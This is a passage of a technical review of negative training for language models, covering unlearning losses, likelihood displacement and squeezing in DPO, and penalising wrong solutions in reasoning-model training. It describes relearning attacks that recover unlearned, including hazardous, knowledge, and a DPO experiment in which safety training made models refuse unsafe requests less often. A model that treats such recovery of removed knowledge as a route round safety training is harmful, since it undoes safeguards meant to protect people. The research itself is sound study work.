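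*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods, nine of them NPO or close relatives, on Llama 3 models of three sizes. It measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. On the smallest model (1 billion parameters), the average margin was −4.01 for the retrained model and −2.03 for NPO. The correct token was typically about 55 times less likely than its competitor after retraining, and about 8 times less likely after NPO.

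The margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, a gap that Yin and colleagues call the margin cliff. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts.

To test whether the gap matters, they fine-tuned each model on 20 of the forgotten questions and then tested it on the rest. The table gives some results for the smallest model on the 10% task. The second column averages four measures of how much of the forgotten text remains, and the last gives the overlap with the correct answers after this relearning. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own output with the unwanted token's logit reduced, and SimNPO is a form of NPO that needs no reference model.

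| Method | Remaining memory (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) | Overlap after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Gradient difference | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| UNDIAL | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

NPO forgot more than the other three and resisted relearning best, but it kept the least utility. It did not clearly beat gradient difference, the method it was meant to replace, although gradient difference broke down on the largest model. None of the fourteen methods reached a forget quality of 0.05. The NPO paper had reported passing that threshold on the same task with a different model, so its result does not hold for every model and setting. Seven variants of NPO with added defences were on average easier to undo than NPO itself, with an overlap of 0.41 after relearning.

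Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to the same fading of NPO's downward push that prevents collapse. Once a token is improbable, NPO barely lowers its probability further, while the retain loss still raises it because the forgotten and retained answers share wording. This explanation is incomplete because gradient difference and UNDIAL mostly stopped in the same range, although their push does not fade to zero with the token's probability. For these two methods, Yin and colleagues have to assume the lower limit that they derive for the others.

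Their fix, margin calibration, adds a loss that keeps pushing until the margin falls below the retrained model's:

(1/κ) × ln(1 + exp(κ × (margin − retrained model's margin)))

The setting κ, here 5, controls how sharply the push stops. The margin is the difference between the logits of the unwanted token and its strongest competitor, so each step lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. With κ at 1 and a target margin of zero, this would be the CRINGE loss with a single candidate.

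Across all fourteen models, the extra training cut the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18. It also cut average utility from 0.27 to 0.11 under a single scoring program, although scores on a broad knowledge test changed little for most of the larger models. On the smallest model, the margins were on average about 31 below the retrained model's, so most of the models had far overshot their target. After the extra training, only two of the fourteen passed the forget-quality test.

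A developer also cannot choose between these losses by comparing loss values. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to forget a class of handwritten digits, adjusting each method until its loss on the forgotten data matched that of a model retrained without that data. The methods' outputs still differed clearly from one another and from the retrained model's. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues also found no family of methods that matches a model retrained without the forget set.

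## 2024 to 2026: where the removed probability goes

Most of the losses described so far control how strongly training lowers an answer's probability, but not which answers become more likely instead. In 2024, researchers began to track where the removed probability went. Much of their evidence comes from DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and often made even the preferred replies less likely.

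Let m be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. Each DPO step then applies two updates of equal weight:

preferred reply: ordinary training, with weight β(1 − σ(βm))

rejected reply: gradient ascent, with weight β(1 − σ(βm))

The weight starts at β ÷ 2 and shrinks as the gap widens. The loss depends only on the gap, so it also falls when both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one does so faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred replies.

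Displacement tends to continue once it has begun. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that had become less likely after one pass through the data, 99.99% became even less likely in the second pass. With the paper's own loss, SquaredPO, only 10.91% did.

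### The squeezing effect

To find where the removed probability goes, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the preferred reply, the rejected reply, rephrasings of both, and other texts such as random strings of English words. All of these became less likely during DPO.

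The probability had moved to the words that were already most likely under the model. Ren and Sutherland built a text from the model's most likely word at each position, and its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred replies more slowly, from −130 to −90.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" describes a squeezing effect and traces it to the softmax function. For a single prediction, a gradient ascent step on the penalised token's loss always lowers that token's probability and always raises that of the most probable other token. Among the remaining tokens, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens and when the penalised token was already unlikely.

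In the running example, the result of one ascent step of size 1 depends heavily on which city the loss penalises:

| | Paris | Lyon | London | the | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After a step against Lyon | 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| After a step against Paris | 0.89 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The step penalises only Lyon, but it also more than halves the probability of London. Ascent raises every other token's logit by that token's probability, so London's logit rises by only 0.03 while Paris's rises by 0.90, and London's share of the probability shrinks. A second step would take Paris to 0.99 and London to 0.005.

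A simple threshold determines which tokens gain from a small step. An unpenalised token becomes more likely if its probability is greater than

sum of the squares of all the probabilities − probability of the penalised token

For a step against Lyon, this threshold is 0.81 − 0.05, or 0.76, and only Paris is above it, so only Paris gains probability. For a step against Paris, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. Squeezing is stronger when the model's distribution is concentrated, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the penalised token is unlikely, because less is subtracted from that sum.

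The unlikelihood loss moves the logits in the same direction, but its step against Lyon would be only one nineteenth as long. Squeezing is therefore mainly a problem for losses that push hard on unlikely text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also finds squeezing when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that is already unlikely. In theory, DPO's weight should have shrunk for such answers, but the study finds that it often does not shrink enough.

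Raising the probability of the model's most likely answer is harmless if that answer is good, but Ren and Sutherland suggest that it could also make the model repeat stock phrases. Their evidence is indirect. They took the model's top choice at each position after giving it the earlier words of the preferred reply, so the resulting text is not what the model would have written by itself.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step can move probability to a third reply, especially one that was already likely. In its demonstration, the preferred reply also gained probability, so squeezing does not always hurt the preferred reply.

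To reduce the squeezing, Ren and Sutherland propose training the model on both the preferred and the rejected replies with the ordinary likelihood loss before applying DPO. The rejected replies are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability, which should reduce the effect. Before DPO, this model's replies won 47% of comparisons with those of a model trained the usual way, according to both ChatGPT and Claude 3. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3, but after six passes the figures fell to 67% and 54%.

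### What produces gibberish

When each logit can change independently, training against "Paris" leads to a sensible wrong answer. "Lyon" gains probability first, and once "Paris" is rare, further gradient ascent moves probability from the function words towards "Lyon". Real models trained by gradient ascent have instead produced text like "always always always", so something missing from the logit example must be responsible. The likely causes are errors that compound from one token to the next, a training signal that never weakens, and weights that many words share.

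Compounding errors make long replies worse. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of 100-token replies will contain at least one nonsense token, and the model has to continue from the broken text. But the model that repeated "always" used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't start the repetition. Yin and colleagues also found that under plain ascent, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps. That loss is computed on supplied text in which every earlier word is correct, so the model was damaged before its own mistakes could accumulate.

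There is better evidence that the damage comes from a push that does not weaken as the model forgets. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make both the weights and the gradients of a simple layered network grow without bound. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes the damage to a factor of 1 ÷ p in the gradient, where p is the probability the model gives a token. This factor concentrates the updates on tokens the model has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues showed with NPO that reducing the weight on the ascent gradient is enough to prevent most of the gibberish.

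But if each word's logit could change independently, pushing endlessly would only make the model more certain of Lyon. The model produces nonsense only if the words share weights. Suppose each city's logit is the sum of its own score and two shared scores, one for cities and one for capitalised words. The logits for "the" and "of" are also sums of their own scores and two shared scores, one for function words and one for lower-case words.

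Ascent against Paris now lowers the scores that Paris shares with Lyon and London. Each step of size 1 lowers both of these scores by the combined probability of "the" and "of", and raises the function words' shared scores by the same amount. This amount starts at 0.02 and grows as the function words become more likely. After nine steps, "the" and "of" have a combined probability of 0.83 and Lyon has 0.09. The function words become the most likely because they have the least in common with Paris. With only one shared score per group, Lyon would stay five times as likely as "the".

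This shift can happen even with a loss whose push fades as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. The unlikelihood loss fades this way, but it pushes in the same direction as a loss that doesn't, and would take the model through much the same states as the answer's probability falls. That may be why almost half of the new answers in the 2026 experiment on negated questions were of the wrong kind, even though that experiment used a bounded loss.

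Because the push doesn't fade, it keeps changing the shared weights after the answer has gone, which damages the model's other outputs. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* estimated how each ascent step affected the forgotten data and the retained data, and found that the harm to the retained data was similar in size to the effect on the forgotten data and followed the same trend. Ordinary training can also affect other outputs. When Ren and Sutherland trained a small network on handwritten digits, it gave images of a 4 a higher probability of being a 9, because the two digits look alike.

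In their 2025 work on unlearning, Li and colleagues sampled replies from the original model and tracked their probabilities during gradient ascent. The most likely replies gained probability at first, as the squeezing effect predicts, then lost it as the aggressive updates degraded the model.

### When the two answers are too similar

Razin and colleagues offer a rival explanation of displacement, centred on shared representations. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. It also has a list for each token, called the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). A DPO step on two single-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

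Suppose each list has one number: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction −2 − (−3), or +1. A move of 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers the logits of "No" and "Never" by 2 and 3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The same training step also adjusts the tokens' own lists in favour of "No", so "No" loses probability only if the effect of moving the embedding is stronger.

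Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They briefly trained each model on the preferred answers in the ordinary way, then applied DPO to a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
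|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The drop in the last row is the largest, but it is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". Displacement matters only when the probability goes to a worse answer, and in these tests that tended to happen when the two answers had similar meanings.

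For longer replies, the theory leads to a similarity score called CHES. To compute it, Razin and colleagues sum the hidden embeddings along each reply, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. They ranked the pairs in two preference data sets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement.

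In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, but the models ended up refusing fewer. Both had already refused most such requests before the training. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a refusal counted as better than a reply that complied. If both replies were of the same type, a separate scoring model chose between them. In over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3, with similar drops on other requests.

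Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred replies prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Neither model was trained to be helpful in this experiment, so the fall in refusals was not a side effect of making them more helpful.

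Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing causes displacement. Razin and colleagues object that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden embedding is fixed and each answer is one token, the preferred answer can never lose probability. In the running example, training DPO to prefer London to Lyon raises London's logit and lowers Lyon's by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. When that amount is 1, London rises from 0.03 to 0.08 and Paris falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. The ascent half of the update would have squeezed probability into Paris on its own, but the other half completely removes that effect.

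The safety experiment also suggests that squeezing is not the full explanation. The models had written both replies themselves, so the rejected ones were probably not very unlikely at the start, and squeezing should have been mild.

The objection is weaker for longer replies. After the first word at which two replies differ, their tokens follow different text, so the updates no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing can then return, which explains why the words the model already rated most likely gained so much in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. Razin and colleagues' theory is also limited, because it assumes that every hidden embedding can move independently, and they say that it is hard to predict which long replies will gain. The two explanations are compatible, because squeezing describes what the ascent half does by itself, while similarity describes when the two halves together fail to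 stop the preferred reply from losing probability.

### Rephrasings of a forgotten answer

The case for squeezing is stronger in unlearning, because there is usually no preferred reply to offset the gradient ascent. Li and colleagues argue that squeezing also explains why a model could still say "She mainly writes in English" after NPO training against a longer sentence that stated the same fact. A model's most likely alternatives to a memorised sentence often restate the same fact.

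To test this, they sampled replies from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model before unlearning and sorted them into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the rest. Another language model judged how close each reply was in meaning to the answer the Llama model was supposed to forget. The most likely group was the closest, and replies written after NPO were only slightly less close. Both were much closer than replies from a model retrained without the data. During NPO training, the most likely replies gained probability and kept it, whereas under plain ascent they eventually lost it.

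Li and colleagues' repair is to penalise the alternatives too. Their token-level version, BS-T, splits the penalty between the forgotten token and the model's current top k tokens:

target = (1 − λ) × forgotten token + λ × model's probabilities over its top k tokens

The loss is the sum of ln p over these tokens, each weighted by its share of the target. In the earlier example, where Paris had fallen to 0.01, a step of plain ascent raised Lyon from 0.495 to 0.57. With λ at 0.5 and k at 2, Lyon rises only to 0.52. The sequence-level version, BS-S, samples whole replies that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set.

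Both versions suit someone who wants to remove a fact in all its wordings, but they are less useful to a test writer who needs believable wrong answers. The top alternatives to "Paris" include "Lyon", and the penalty treats it the same as a rephrasing of "Paris".

The next table compares the methods on the 10% task of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The TOFU scores are for the 1-billion-parameter model, and higher is better. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. The last column shows accuracy on a broad knowledge test after training against the WMDP material.

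| Method | TOFU forgetting | TOFU utility | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 26% | 28% | 52% |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 26% | 27% | 54% |

On TOFU, NPO already removed about as much knowledge as the new methods, whose clearer gain is in how much other knowledge the models kept. General knowledge was 58% before unlearning and fell 4 points with BS-S and 14 with NPO. The TOFU forgetting score is a poor test of the repair because it combines measures like those that had missed the rephrasings. Ratings from a judge model are more relevant. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the judge rated replies after BS-T and BS-S as more natural and further from the forgotten answers than replies after older methods.

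### Easing off when the rejected reply is already unlikely

If the harm comes from pushing on text that is already improbable, training could check for that and ease off. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected reply's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the rejected reply's tokens. At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At s = 0.10 the gate is 0.5. At s = 0.01 it is 0.01, and the downward push has nearly stopped. The gate also makes the gap between the replies count for less in the loss, so DPO's weight shrinks more slowly and the preferred reply continues to get an upward push.

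Mouiche and Bahi measured how log-probability changed in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The first column of numbers shows how much the gap between preferred and rejected replies grew.

| Training | Gap | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Ordinary training on both replies, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
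| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Standard DPO had the widest gap and did the most damage, so the gap alone is a misleading measure of success. Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the harm to unrelated replies, but the preferred replies still lost probability here. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that sets fixed targets for how much the replies' probabilities should change, did almost as well as the gate.

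The amount of squeezing to repair varied widely. On the same data, DPO lowered the preferred replies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by only 0.06. With the gate, preferred replies gained probability in all eight combinations of model and data set. Judge models also preferred the gated models' replies in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, too few to distinguish the lower rates from chance.

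*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a different repair, which keeps the loss but computes its gradient after shifting the logits slightly. The paper proves that a shift in a suitable direction weakens the squeezing. In a small model that reproduces the effect, only one class gained probability without the shift.

### Following the negative half through training

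The squeezing effect describes one update, and a training run has hundreds or thousands of them. Wang and colleagues doubt that the description carries over to losses like DPO, where the upward half of each update changes the model as well. They developed a method called endpoint probing to follow the two halves separately:

1. Train the model to the end and let it answer prompts that were not in the training data. These answers are the endpoints.
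2. Return to a checkpoint saved during training and compute the gradient of the likelihood loss on the endpoints.
3. Compute the gradient of each half of the training loss at the same checkpoint.
4. Take the inner product of the two gradients. A positive score means that this half was moving the model towards its eventual answers, and a negative score means that it was moving the model away.

Gradients are additive, so the scores of the loss's two halves sum to the score of the whole. Wang and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the scores and the actual effect of one update.

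They first tested NPO without any term that raises an answer's probability, on Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The score was positive at every checkpoint over 70 steps, so negative training alone steered the models steadily towards particular replacement answers, even though the loss specifies none. This result is partly built into the method, because the endpoints are defined as wherever training ended up. The score also doesn't measure whether the endpoint is a good answer, and a model moving steadily towards a rephrasing of the fact it was meant to forget could score positive too.

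In DPO, the effect of the negative half depended on the prompts and the stage of training. On prompts like those in the training data, the positive half produced nearly all of the movement towards the model's final answers. On prompts from a different data set, the positive half moved a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half moved it away from them. Later, these effects reversed. In a Qwen model, the negative half also moved the model towards its final answers only in the later phase.

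Pulling away from the final answers was not necessarily harmful. The negative half had a negative score early in training, and the positive half had one late in training. Wang and colleagues removed each half at that stage, in separate runs, and the win rate fell both times, so each half seems to restrain the other usefully. In two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part never dominated and mostly offset the positive part. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the arithmetic of a single update is still the same in these methods.

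Wang and colleagues then built a version of DPO that moves gradually from the positive half to the negative half. It had a higher win rate than standard DPO on each model they tested, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is surprising because the schedule can start with only the positive half and end with only the negative half, and removing either half at those stages had lowered the win rate. The difference may be due to the gradual change or to the extra weight on the remaining half, which can be up to twice the usual amount.

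## 2025 to 2026: penalising the model's own sampled answers

Developers now typically train reasoning models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The updated model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats. The wrong solutions are negative examples that change as the model does, whereas the forget set in unlearning stays the same.

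### A reward of −1

The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, makes one update for each sampled solution:

weights ← weights + η × R × gradient of ln P(solution given the problem)

η is the step size and R is the reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The update is ordinary training on the model's own text when R is +1, and gradient ascent on the likelihood loss, which ruined many models in unlearning, when R is −1.

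Sampling fresh answers from the model makes the update much milder. For a one-token answer with probability p, gradient ascent lowers the logit by 1 − p, but the model gives that answer in only a fraction p of its samples, so the average decrease is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when p is 0.90, peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.50 and drops to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. As with the unlikelihood loss, the decrease approaches zero as p does. The logit of every other token j rises by p × p_j on average, so the most likely alternatives rise the most.

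### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of this training separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight solutions to each. One run used only the right solutions and another only the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the model with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from both. GRPO scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

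The table shows the share of test problems the model answered correctly in one sample, or in at least one of 256 samples. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder exam.

| Training | MATH, 1 sample | MATH, 256 samples | AIME 2025, 1 sample | AIME 2025, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
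| Right solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Wrong solutions, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong solutions raised single-sample accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO did, although the model never trained on a correct solution. It also preserved the model's ability to find a correct answer when given many attempts, which training on correct solutions reduced. The AIME figures for 256 samples are less informative because the exam has only 30 problems and the lead over the untrained model is just two problems.

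Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed close to its original level when they penalised wrong solutions and fell quickly when they rewarded right ones. They attribute this to the gradient, since rewarding a solution lowers the logits of all alternatives, including other right solutions, while penalising one shifts probability from it to alternatives the model already favours. A bonus for high entropy would not have the same effect, because it flattens the distribution and makes nonsensical tokens more likely.

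The gradient explanation is incomplete, because the two halves of the loss have the same gradient when averaged over all possible solutions. Every solution is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong solutions raises the total probability of right ones by the same amount. The runs must have differed because training in practice uses a few samples per problem, several updates per batch and limits on the size of each change.

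Small samples alone could explain much of the gap in entropy. Suppose a problem has two right solutions, equally likely at first, and the model samples only one of them. Rewarding that solution makes the model more likely to sample it again, so the model can end up favouring it by chance. Penalising wrong solutions instead raises the probability of both right ones equally.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Penalties alone brought out an ability the model already had, and it reached 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. GRPO brought it to 93.9%, while rewarding right solutions alone did not help.

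They also report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong solutions alone. Adding the right solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented this. They call this method Weighted-REINFORCE.

### Models that got worse

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with different training problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone still raised the reward, though less than penalties and rewards together. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no specialised mathematical training, made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without showing any working. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse with either penalties or rewards alone.

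Tang and colleagues conclude that Zhu and colleagues' result holds only for certain models. They point out that Qwen2.5-Math had seen a lot of reasoning text before this training, which suggests that penalties work when good alternatives are already likely. But the distilled model deteriorated even though it was much better at mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math, so prior competence is not enough to prevent deterioration.

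The training set-ups also differed, with batch sizes that imply four updates per batch of samples for Zhu and colleagues and sixteen for Tang and colleagues. By the last of the sixteen, the samples came from an older version of the model. Tang and colleagues also found that negative examples widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the text-generation software and those computed by the training software. Because of this gap, even new samples are drawn from slightly different probabilities than the ones being trained.

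They attribute the garbled text to probability that keeps moving from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Shared weights, which can cause a model to produce gibberish after unlearning, probably contribute too.

A few positive examples seem to prevent most of the damage. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, on all three models. Its average scores over five benchmarks were 37.4% against DAPO's 36.3%, 45.3% against 44.1%, and 60.9% against 60.1%. However, Tang and colleagues reported each run at its best point on those same benchmarks, which would hide a later collapse.

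*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did find instability with a similar method. GRPO replaces each reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so the advantages sum to zero. Yu and colleagues show that, because of this balance, the update does not directly push unsampled solutions up or down. They then divided the positive advantages by ten so that unsampled solutions would gain in proportion to their probability.

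This version beat GRPO across the tested sample counts on all three mathematics benchmarks, and entropy kept rising. But the method could become unstable, and Yu and colleagues warn of collapse late in training, when wrong solutions that the model is overconfident about displace right ones. In a separate control, simply encouraging entropy worsened performance and led to repetitive output.

Weighted-REINFORCE also gives right solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, and Zhu and colleagues report no decline with it. This may be because it uses raw rewards. When 90% of the model's samples are right, the right solutions have a total weight of 0.09 per sample and the wrong ones 0.10, so the two nearly balance. In Yu and colleagues' version, the total weight of the wrong solutions stays ten times that of the right ones, however accurate the model becomes.

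### Penalties on the length of wrong answers

Another kind of collapse produces very short answers. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to reason more briefly. The reward included a bonus for brevity on correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty on wrong answers that depended on their length. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the average tokens per answer.

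| Length penalty on wrong answers | After 600 updates | After 1,200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| None, second run | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| Weight 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| Weight 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| Weight 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

The untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. Five runs are too few to show that the penalty was responsible.

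Lee and colleagues blame the shortening of answers on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales up even tiny differences. It also cancels the penalty's weight, so a weight of 0.01 would have as strong an effect as 0.10 in such groups. This part of the explanation is sound, but the reward formula they print for these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which should make answers longer. Either the formula contains a sign error or something else shortened the answers.

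### Right steps inside wrong solutions

GRPO gives every token of a wrong solution the same negative advantage, even though most of the solution's steps may be correct. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly, but then leaves 29 out of the final set and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list as well as the omission.

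Deng and colleagues measured the effect on correct solutions by applying a single GRPO update for one problem, recording how the log-probability of the sampled correct solutions changed, and resetting the model before the next problem. Some correct solutions barely gained probability, and others lost it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, and it is related to the likelihood displacement seen in DPO. When they removed the part of the update that penalises incorrect solutions, the correct ones generally gained much more probability, although on one of the three models some gained less.

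The cause they identify resembles Razin and colleagues' account of DPO. If a right and a wrong solution produce similar hidden embeddings, lowering a token in one also lowers similar tokens in the other. Their remedy scores each token of a wrong solution in three steps:

1. Take the inner product of the hidden embedding at that token with the embedding at every position in the right solutions.
2. Weight each product by how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions.
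3. Add up the results.

A high score means that penalising the token would make the right solutions less likely. The method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much reinforcing one right solution makes the others more likely. In the primes example, high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

In the single-update test, on all three models, NTHR raised the probability of correct solutions more than GRPO did. In five comparisons using full training, it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, on a 3-billion-parameter model, came mainly from six extra correct answers on two small exams, while scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell. The evidence for keeping some negative training is similarly modest, since removing it altogether lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B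 from 41.1% to 39.8%.

### Why old mistakes do more damage

Generating solutions takes a lot of compute, so developers often reuse each batch for many updates. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this is especially risky for wrong solutions. Repeated training can raise a correct solution's probability only as far as 1. But a wrong solution stays in the batch even after the model has stopped producing it, so further updates can keep lowering its log-probability without limit.

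Their method, TOPR, multiplies the update for each wrong solution by a weight:

weight = the smaller of 1 and (current probability of the solution ÷ its probability when sampled)

Correct solutions keep their full weight, so the model can still learn quickly from a good solution to which it now gives a low probability. The next table applies this to a penalty on Paris, using stored samples drawn when Paris had a probability of 0.90. The figures are the average downward push on the logit for Paris.

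| Samples | Push at p = 0.90 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Stored | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Stored, with TOPR's weight | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Once Paris has become rare, the stored samples push about 90 times as hard as fresh ones without the weight, and exactly as hard with it. NPO uses a similar weight in unlearning. With β set to 1 and the sampling model as the reference, NPO's weight for very unlikely text is about twice TOPR's.

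The ratio covers the whole solution, so it can shrink quickly. If each token of a 500-token solution becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to about 0.007. TOPR may therefore stop penalising a long wrong solution well before its individual steps become rare.

Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16 stored solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were invalid, meaning they lacked the phrase "The answer is". Some of these could still have been readable text in the wrong format. With PPO, the model stopped improving because PPO ignores samples once their probabilities have changed much. With TOPR, the model kept improving and the share of invalid solutions fell greatly.

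Training on correct solutions alone was stable but gave lower accuracy. TOPR worked best when correct solutions had about 10% to 20% of the total weight, and accuracy dropped markedly when they had more than half. In a longer experiment with repeated sampling, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with incorrect ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they chose solutions at random.

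### "Member member"

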